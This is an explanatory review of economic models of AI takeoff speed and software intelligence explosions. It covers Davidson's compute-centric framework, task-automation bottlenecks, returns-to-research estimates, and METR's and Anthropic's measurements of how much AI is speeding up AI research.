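With λ at 0.6, doubling the pace takes 3.2 times as many researchers. Suppose the twelvefold yearly growth comes from a fourfold increase in training compute and a threefold gain in software efficiency. Doubling the number of software researchers on the first day would raise software's contribution about 1.5-fold, from 0.48 orders of magnitude a year to 0.72. The four-order gap would then take 3.0 years to close instead of 3.7. The actual saving would be smaller, because the extra researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner and progress would slow again.

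Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative software research brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Permanently doubling the research done each year would eventually make software 2.4 times as efficient as it would otherwise be. This one-time gain would take years to arrive. If research spending is growing 25% a year, software would be 1.7 times as efficient after three years without a penalty for parallel work. With a penalty (λ = 0.6), and the returns adjusted to fit the same historical record, it would be 1.4 times as efficient.

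The delay is longer in hardware. Davidson fits his growth law to past data and finds that every doubling of cumulative hardware research has been followed by about five doublings of operations per dollar. If cumulative research grew 17% a year, chip performance per dollar would double roughly every nine months. But the cumulative total includes decades of earlier work, so it responds slowly to new spending. If annual spending growth jumps from 5% to 17%, the total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate above 10%, and a three-year takeoff would be over long before then.

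He suspects his forecast is too slow, because he assumes that spending grows faster after wake-up but doesn't jump at the start. If annual spending suddenly doubled, growth in the cumulative total would immediately rise from 5% to 10%. But he isn't sure the field could make good use of so much money at once.

### Limits on talent and chip supply

Davidson himself raises the main objections in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He writes that new people may need years before they can contribute at the cutting edge, especially in hardware, and that the complex supply chain makes chip production hard to expand. Money arriving after wake-up might then raise salaries and chip prices more than it speeds up progress. These are among his reasons for putting the probability of a takeoff longer than five years at about 40%.

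On talent, he answers that the field can recruit people who already have most of the necessary skills, such as physicists, materials scientists and the mathematically trained staff of finance companies. The number of papers about covid-19 rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020 as scientists changed subject, which made him more confident that researchers can move quickly. He grants that the newcomers probably contributed much less than the established experts. The comparison is weaker still for chips, because a newcomer may have to learn manufacturing processes that only a few companies use.

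His growth rates already allow for some of this. At 17% a year, hardware research doubles only every four years, and he considers a doubling in two years "a pretty tall order". TSMC increased its staff by 8% a year while its revenue grew much faster, and he doubts any company could keep that up for long.

He replies that a very fast takeoff needs few new chips, because developers could train on a larger share of the existing stock. Training one model across far more chips requires new engineering, though, and he doesn't know how long that would take. Chip plants would also have trouble switching from ordinary processors to chips suited to AI. His reply is therefore strongest when the gap is small enough for one large increase in the share of chips used for training to cover most of it, while for a gap of four orders of magnitude the supply of new chips matters again.

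Davidson switches to a new growth rate at wake-up. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI, instead represents the difficulty of scaling up production by imposing adjustment costs on computing capacity and other equipment. These costs make very rapid expansion expensive, so investors have a reason to spread it out even when they expect a high return.

Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) adds that a rush of money is likely to be badly spent. A technology that is lucrative and important for national security attracts rival teams that duplicate one another's work and investors who can't tell good projects from bad. A commenter replied that many other fields have secretive competitors and ill-informed investors, so the historical data already include that waste. The commenter accepted that excitement about AI could eventually exceed anything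 in those data, but expected this to change the overall result little.

Kannegieter also considers a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which he estimates would delay AI by 20 months while another manufacturer caught up with TSMC. He cites an April 2023 survey in which international relations scholars put the chance of an attack within a year at about 24% on average, though no attack came in that time. Another commenter argued that new American plants would reduce the danger after about five years. The Full Takeoff Model doesn't allow for such an interruption, because its chip supply only grows.

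### Investment since 2023

The original simulation placed wake-up at around 2034, but investment began to surge in 2023, the year Davidson published his work. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from about $10 billion in the year to January 2022 to $115 billion in the year to January 2025, and reached $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend roughly $500 billion between them that year on data centres and other capital projects.

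Investors acted before AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, the threshold Davidson had chosen. Judging from AI revenues in 2023, he thought it could readily automate less than 1%. Investors seem to have responded to what they expected AI to become, which Davidson had allowed for by suggesting that impressive demonstrations might attract money.

Growth has since exceeded Davidson's best guesses for the period after wake-up. He calculated that spending on the largest training run would at first grow 2.6-fold a year, but the training costs that Epoch AI tracks have risen 3.5-fold a year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew at a continuous rate of about 80% a year between 2022 and 2025, compared with his 22% for chip production. Nvidia's figure includes higher prices and a shift of production capacity from other products to AI chips, so it doesn't show that 22% was wrong. Davidson dismissed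 the AI chip market's rapid growth as a guide because of this shift in capacity. The $500 billion is only about 0.5% of world output, a twentieth of his ceiling for spending on computing.

Staffing is harder to compare, because company headcounts mix researchers with sales and support staff. OpenAI went from a little over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 in the year to mid-2025. Davidson expected only 25% growth for AI software research, a field he guessed had about 20,000 high-quality researchers worldwide. But OpenAI's growth is weak evidence about the whole field, because a company can grow by hiring from its rivals, which doesn't increase the number of people with frontier experience.

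The early surge has also used up some of the room for growth that would have been left for takeoff. The largest known training run grew about 170-fold between mid-2022 and Grok 4 in 2025. If the world's AI computing grew 2.5-fold a year, it grew about 16-fold over those three years, so the largest run's share rose roughly tenfold. This tenfold rise is one of the three to four orders of magnitude that Davidson thought were available in 2022.

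Developers could regain room to scale up a single training run without intending to. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. If the largest runs stay near Grok 4's size while the supply of computing grows 2.5-fold a year, their share of that supply will fall by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. A company that later found a reason to put all its computing into one run could then make a larger jump than it could have made in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the data-centre campuses already under discussion for 2030 could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations, 20 to 600 times the size of Grok 4's.

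## Partial automation and the move of researchers to the remaining tasks

New researchers need time to become useful, but a laboratory can also get more from its current researchers by having AI do some of their tasks and moving them to the remaining ones. Growth economists describe this with a task model, in which research consists of many tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. AI takes over a share *f* of the tasks, and people divide their time among the others.

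Suppose 100 researchers spread themselves evenly over ten tasks, and the project can go no faster than its slowest task. AI takes over two tasks and does them so quickly that they never hold anything up. The 20 people who used to do them join the other eight tasks, so each now has 12.5 people instead of 10, and output rises by a quarter. The same reasoning works for any share:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

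Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by at most 1/0.8 = 1.25, automating 40% by at most 1/0.6 = 1.67, and automating half by at most 2. The whole gain comes from researchers moving to the remaining tasks. If the 20 researchers had stopped working instead, the other eight tasks would have gone no faster.

The formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, assumes that people are as productive in their new tasks as in their old ones. That is doubtful if AI frees up programmers and most of the remaining work is choosing research directions.

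### How easily one task makes up for another

A team can often make up for a shortage of work on one task by doing more of another. If code takes very little effort to write, for example, researchers can run several rough experiments instead of a single carefully planned one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At σ = 0, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of another at all. At σ = 1 or more, unlimited work on some tasks would raise total output without limit.

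The standard formula combines the work done on each task, *x*, into research output *R*:

$$R = \left(\int_0^1 x_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When σ is below 1, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so a task with unlimited AI labour contributes nothing to the sum. Only the human tasks count, and each of them gets *L*/(1 − *f*) people, where *L* is the total number of researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that this gives a ceiling on output:

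$$\frac{R}{L} \le (1-f)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

Setting σ to zero gives Amdahl's law again. The ceiling rises steeply with σ, but only if there is enough AI labour to reach it:

| Assumption | 20% of tasks automated | 40% automated | 80% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0, unlimited AI labour | 1.25 | 1.67 | 5 |
| σ = 0.5, unlimited AI labour | 1.56 | 2.8 | 25 |
| σ = 2/3, unlimited AI labour | 1.95 | 4.6 | 125 |
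| σ = 2/3, AI supplies as much labour as people do | 1.54 | 1.94 | 2 |

In the last row total labour has only doubled, so output can't more than double, however many tasks AI can do. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies the same three influences on how much AI speeds up a research field: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

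Davidson's estimates are close to the top row. His conservative estimate is that by the time AI can readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it will have automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which would speed up progress about 1.3 times. His somewhat aggressive estimate is that it will have automated 40% of them, for a speedup of about 1.8 times. He gives a 15% chance that the speedup is below 1.3 times and a 30% chance that it is above 1.8 times.

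According to Tadepalli, though, Davidson's model uses a σ of 0.67, which would allow much larger gains if AI labour were unlimited. Duplicated effort and a shortage of AI labour could explain the difference. If AI supplies only as much labour as people do, and λ is 0.6, automating 20% of the tasks makes progress 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% makes it 1.5 times as fast.

Automation speeds up AI progress more as AI takes over more tasks. In Davidson's simulations in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, it shortens the time AI takes to get from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks by a factor of about 2.5. A takeoff that lasts three years with automation would last about seven and a half years without it.

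He grants that laboratories may be slow to adopt their own AI systems and that the tasks AI still can't do will hold progress back. He used to worry more about the last few tasks, but he now thinks that AI able to do 90% of cognitive work would speed up research and attract so much investment that AI would soon be able to do the remaining 10%. This argument works only if the last tasks are not far harder than the others, so it depends on the size of the effective compute gap.

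### Why lasting acceleration needs both capability and efficiency

Most growth models treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

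Tadepalli instead separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output AI produces per unit of computing on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it already performs, that counts as efficiency.

He asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers, *L*, and a fixed stock of chips for running AI, *Z*. As the technology level *A* rises, the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to *A* to the power −μ, and AI output per chip grows in proportion to *A* to the power η. Research output then has two ceilings:

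$$R \le L\,A^{\frac{\mu}{1-\sigma}} \qquad\qquad R \le L + cZA^{\eta}$$

The ceiling on the left is what people could achieve on the remaining tasks if AI labour were unlimited. The ceiling on the right is total human and AI labour, where the constant *c* converts chips into the equivalent number of researchers.

Under the growth law, the pace of progress keeps rising only if *R* grows faster than *A* to the power β/λ, and it can't do that unless both ceilings do. This gives two conditions:

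$$r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1 \qquad\qquad r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1$$

Tadepalli calls these the capability returns and the efficiency returns. He also proves the converse, that progress accelerates whenever both returns exceed 1, because research output grows about as fast as the slower-growing ceiling once *A* is large.

If only efficiency improves quickly enough, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but human researchers still have to do the rest, and those tasks eventually limit the speed of research. If only capability improves quickly enough, AI learns to do more and more tasks, but the same chips have to handle all of them. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. Without these gains, the AI workforce stays the same size while ideas get harder to find.

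### From task lengths to an automated share

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the growth in capability from "time horizons". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person takes to complete a set of software and research tasks. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best systems has doubled about every 131 days.

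To estimate the share of research that AI can automate, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. So the automated share is the fraction of all working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon. He fits a curve to the lengths of 96 METR tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Above four hours, the fraction of hours spent on tasks longer than a given length is proportional to that length to the power −1.31. Each doubling of the horizon beyond four hours therefore automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

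Some of the growth in time horizons comes from bigger training runs, which can't contribute when the stock of chips is fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. At the rate from software alone, the share of work left to people would fall by about 70% a year. He also estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Half the weight in that estimate goes to the falling cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test. Staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year.

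Efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research labour at 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to produce the next doubling. Capability returns are 3.45. Both central estimates meet the condition for acceleration, but the ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

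Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. Progress accelerated in 49% of draws. In another 37%, only capability was sufficient, in 7% only efficiency was, and in the remaining 7% neither was. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of draws. The growth rate of efficiency is also his largest source of uncertainty.

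The capability estimate depends on little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. If Tadepalli fits the curve only to tasks longer than one hour, the exponent drops from 1.31 to 0.52. Either this change alone or setting σ to zero instead of his preferred 0.61 would still leave the capability returns at about 1.4. Both changes together would lower them to about 0.5, and progress would not keep accelerating.

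The result gives a condition for acceleration but doesn't determine how long a takeoff would last. If returns are barely above 1, progress could take a long time to become much faster. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. In his model, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the model is unsuitable for studying full automation.

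### A simpler model with a date

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), researcher Thomas Kwa uses the task model to forecast dates for AI R&D automation. He deliberately makes the model conservative by assuming that no task can substitute for another and that AI never automates everything. As effective compute grows, the automated share of tasks, *f*, follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly in the middle and then approaching 100% ever more slowly. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, which multiplies the effect of their labour by 1/(1 − *f*). This speeds up software progress, which raises effective compute and automates more tasks.

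Kwa assumes that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026, and that software was becoming five times as efficient each year. His median date for 99% automation is 2032, so going from roughly a third automated to 99% takes about six or seven years. In most runs, AI software becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold.

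Much of that growth comes from computing power, which in the model grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Automating 99% of tasks makes human labour count for 100 times as much, but Kwa gives labour a small exponent in his version of the growth law. A hundredfold increase in labour therefore speeds up software research only about 1.6 to 5 times across his range of exponents, if computing power is held fixed.

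The inputs are educated guesses, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the exercise. The model would be hard to test against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Still, the date is fairly stable, since to push it beyond 2036 he had to assume both that automation comes slowly and that software improvements quickly get harder to find.

### Low-hanging fruit

Kwa and Tadepalli both expect the gains from automation to last, because researchers stay free to do other work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a case in which they don't. Possible improvements to an algorithm are like apples on a tree. People can reach all of them with enough effort. AI agents, which work on a problem without step-by-step supervision, pick faster and more cheaply but can reach only the low ones. If *a* is the fraction within the agents' reach, then:

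$$\text{apples remaining} = a\,e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-a)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here *x* is spending and *r* is the rate at which spending finds apples, with *H* for humans and *A* for agents. Agents appear only in the first term because they have no effect on the high apples. Suppose agents can reach 40% of the remaining apples. They soon find nearly all of these, and then extra spending on agents achieves almost nothing. Humans keep working on the other 60%, finding the same fraction of them each year as before.

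Progress therefore jumps once, then returns to its old rate until a new model can make further gains. For the same reason, running an agent twice doesn't double the benefit. As of March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated an agent's contribution to a well-studied optimisation problem at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

Cunningham and Shetty's examples come mostly from efforts to train small language models faster. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to his training code over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut training time by roughly 11%. In a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible, the AI-assisted improvements that Cunningham and Shetty examined each saved about 1%, mainly by using standard programming techniques. One human contribution, a new optimisation method called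 Muon, saved 21% and has since been used to train much larger models.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April suggests that agents can sometimes do fairly high-level research tasks. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

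The apple-picking model also covers only what agents do by themselves, though Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that AI makes human researchers faster too. New models arrive so often, and human discoveries open up so much new work for agents, that a series of separate jumps could look like a steady acceleration. The acceleration would become self-sustaining if each doubling of the agents' time horizon let them more than double the next generation's horizon. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond what agents can make now.

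### What AI companies have measured

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, September 2026) divides the company's model research into 378 task categories, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), reports that Claude leads 26% of the work.

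If "leads" meant "fully automates", Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35. Tadepalli's method suggests a much higher automated share. His fitted curve puts about 88% of research hours in tasks shorter than 16 hours, and METR estimated this year that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could handle tasks of at least that length. Much of the difference is probably because METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which most real research lacks. Tadepalli's returns depend on how fast the human share shrinks rather than on its current level, so the mismatch doesn't refute them, but it is a reason to doubt that test tasks represent research well.

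Coding has changed most. Favaro and Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. They also describe a bottleneck of the kind Amdahl's law predicts, with people now struggling to review all the new code.

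Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research that extra code might represent. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI gave no help with anything else. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is 1, research output per person rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

Output per person rises by nearly the same factor whether σ is 0.5 (about 2.8) or 2 (about 2.9). At σ = 0.5, people would use most of the time they save on coding for other work, so an eightfold increase in code implies that AI made coding 23 times as fast. At σ = 2, they would spend more time on coding than before, so the same increase implies that AI made coding only five times as fast.

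At σ = 0, the amount of code would at most have doubled, because researchers would have no use for more than that without more of everything else. The eightfold rise is therefore evidence against the assumption of no substitution in Kwa's own February model, at least if the extra code is useful.

Kwa mentions that people at METR have AI write tools they would never have written by hand. AI code also tends to be longer. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Kwa's estimate falls to about twofold after allowing for longer code and for AI being less help with critical code. His central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

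Asking people how much AI helps them is less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing four times as much as they would without AI. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants thought AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed can increase more than value when people save a lot of time on tasks that matter little.

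Developers can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial used older models, and repeating it has become hard. As METR (2026) explained in February, so many developers now refuse to work without AI that a new trial probably understates the benefit.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

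When researchers become more productive, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because it also depends on computing. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55. Under this rule, progress is about 1.8 times as fast if researchers are 2.8 times as productive, and they would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

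Other estimates of the productivity gain needed to double the pace of progress are higher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about fivefold. The post also quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain the company observes, which would be about fortyfold if staff are right that they are four times as productive. Redwood Research is very sceptical of that estimate and expects a fortyfold gain to do much more than double the pace.

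METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress directly. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the main statistical estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

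*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If so, AI's contribution alone made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, which is close to what Kwa's estimate implies.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

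*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated in a public document in August that AI had less than doubled its research speed. A confidential version of the document gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and allowed that the true figure might be higher.

A speed-up of 1.7 or 1.8 is near the top of the range Davidson expected at the start of his takeoff, when AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work. AI research is probably easier to automate than most other work, so the share of cognitive work that AI can do across the economy may still be some way below a fifth. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year.

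## Returns to research once AI does all of it

Once AI does all of the research, better software increases the supply of research labour, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. But each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The returns to research, *r*, show which effect is stronger.

### Why the dividing line is 1

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, illustrate this with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers will need three months for the first and four researchers will need four and a half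 for the second, so each doubling takes longer than the last even though the workforce keeps doubling.

Now suppose that ideas get harder to find more slowly, so that successive doublings take two papers, then three, then four and a half. These doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and 1.1 months, and an endless series of them would finish within eight months.

Progress holds steady if each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because a workforce twice as large finishes them in the same time. In the long run, the total number of papers ever written doubles each time efficiency doubles, which is what *r* = 1 means. In the example that slows down, *r* is about 0.6, and in the one that accelerates, it is about 1.7.

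The growth law leads to the same threshold. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden divide research effort into AI labour, which grows in step with the level of software *A*, and computing power for experiments, which stays fixed. Labour has an exponent α, which they set at 0.5. The growth rate of software is then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto \frac{(A^{\alpha})^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}} = A^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}$$

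Growth accelerates if *r* = λα/β is above 1. This is the earlier ratio λ/β multiplied by α, because only the labour part of research effort is growing. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiments, which other researchers dispute.

The threshold can also be expressed as a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. It compares how strongly each improvement in AI feeds into the next generation with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one generation to the next, and below 1 their effects die away. A company could cross the threshold before anyone saw progress accelerate, and could also make fast progress without crossing it. Companies that learn from one another's improvements could push the whole field above 1 even if none of them would get there alone.

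### From the threshold to a timetable

The time software takes to double is inversely proportional to its growth rate, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the doubling time by 2 to the power β − λα. Davidson and Houlden write *p* for λα, which makes β equal to *p*/*r* and gives this rule:

$$T_{\text{next}} = T_{\text{last}} \times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

Here *p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel research labour doubles. *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and *p* determines how quickly it does so. Eth and Davidson leave out the parallel-work penalty, which is equivalent to setting *p* to 1. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last if *r* is 0.7, and 37% less time if *r* is 3. If *p* is 0.3 instead, each doubling takes 9% longer or 13% less time, respectively.

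Taken literally, the rule allows infinite progress in a finite time whenever *r* stays above 1. Software must have some limit, since no program could make a pocket calculator do the work of a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden therefore reduce *r* by a constant amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

The median case assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes progress eight times as fast, which cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. It also attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. Software alone, at its recent pace, would therefore need six years, or 24 doublings, to match three years of total progress. At 11 days each, 24 doublings take about nine months.

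That figure ignores any change in pace. With *p* at 0.3 and the limit 11 years of total progress away, or 88 doublings, the rule gives the following:

| *r* at full automation | Change in doubling time at first | Time for three years of progress | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer each time | 12 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter each time | 7 months | 4.4 years |
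| 2.4 | 11% shorter each time | 3 months | About 10 years |

In the median case, where *r* starts at 1.2, acceleration saves less than two months. After about 15 doublings, *r* falls below 1 and progress, by then only a third faster than at the start, begins to slow. The first three years' worth of progress takes seven months, but the next three years' worth takes about 19.

Much of this depends on how quickly *r* falls. If it stayed at 1.2, the second three years' worth of progress would take less than three months instead of 19. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption of a straight-line decline could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, or collapse much earlier because further gains require enormous experiments.

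Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. In an example from Eth and Davidson, the first doubling of software takes a month and *r* is 0.7. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they think may be comparable to the current yearly improvement in frontier AI from software and computing combined.

### The initial jump

The size of the first jump depends on how much research labour full automation adds. Davidson and Houlden suppose that an AI company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply research labour by 900.

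They chose those numbers to fix the starting point, and the real numbers could be very different. Eth and Davidson expect that a company with enough computing power to train the first such system could run millions of copies of it. But the first AI to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

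In Davidson and Houlden's formula, having 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, is a 900-fold increase in labour but makes software progress only about 15 times as fast. The extra researchers multiply the pace by 30 to the power 0.3, or 2.8. The faster thinking multiplies it by 30 to the power 0.5, or 5.5, which is more because it doesn't cause duplicated work.

Researchers' own guesses are similar. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated that this workforce would speed up AI progress as a whole by 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert that mean to a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, such as fewer bugs or better use of small experiments, the total was a 28-fold speed-up in software. The sample is very small, and the gap between the two software figures suggests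 that the researchers did not have settled views.

The paper uses a range of 2 to 32 for the initial jump in speed, with a median of 8, below most of these estimates, because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements by then. The final result is very sensitive to this choice because doubling the initial speed halves every later doubling time. With the other inputs at their medians, three years of progress take about two and a half years if the jump is twofold and less than two months if it is 32-fold.

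### How fast software has improved

Researchers estimate *r* from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Neither rate is easy to measure, but the data on efficiency are better, because researchers can compare how much computation old and new algorithms need to reach the same result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

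Eth and Davidson collected this and other measurements:

| Software | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training | 16 months (OpenAI) or 9 months (Epoch AI) |
| Translation, training | 4 to 6 months |
| Playing Go, training | 4 months |
| Playing the computer game Dota, training | 25 days |
| Language models, training | 8 months |
| Language models, cost of running | 3.6 months |
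| Algorithms of all kinds, median | About 34 months |

The figures for translation and games cover short periods and are rougher than the rest. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to language models. The training figure of eight months leaves out improvements that developers make after pretraining, and the running-cost figure of 3.6 months includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so they settled on about six months.

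Davidson and Houlden halve this to the three months in their median case because they measure software in units of labour. They count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Better training makes AI more capable and also reduces the compute it needs, and they judge the added capability to be worth more than the extra copies.

### Estimates of *r*

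Most estimates measure research input by the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's central estimates for five fields. Tadepalli adds two estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) and a range for the chess estimate by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
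| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Image recognition (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 1.6 | |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | |

Language models are the most relevant of these fields, and theirs is the only range shown entirely above 1. But all these figures come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Tadepalli's own central estimate, 1.07, is barely above the threshold of 1.

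Eth and Davidson estimate an *r* of about 4 for algorithms as a whole. They divide the median improvement, 28% a year, by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, roughly 7% a year. They advise taking this estimate "with an especially large grain of salt". After allowing for capability gains and improvements after pretraining, they give a best guess of 1 to 4 for AI software. They cut that to 0.5 to 2 if the stock of hardware stops growing.

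Davidson and Houlden narrow this down with a series of adjustments to Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition:

| Step | *r* afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Image-recognition estimate | 1.4 | Data, with a wide range |
| Add gains in capability (× 2) | 2.8 | Judgement, guided by data suggesting 1.7 or 2.5 |
| Add gains after pretraining (× 1.45) | 4 | Judgement |
| Stop growth in computing for experiments | 3 | Judgement |
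| Stop growth in the scale of hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 | Two measured rates, and a judgement about why they differ |
| Allow for falling returns up to 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 | Calculation from a guessed limit |

Only the first number is a direct estimate of *r*. The final figure is close to it only because the upward and downward adjustments almost cancel.

Doubling *r* for capability is the largest adjustment. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7, while studies of how productivity varies among people suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden trust the experiments more but chose 2. With the other adjustments unchanged, using 1.7 would have given an *r* of 1.0, exactly on the threshold, and using 2.5 would have given 1.5.

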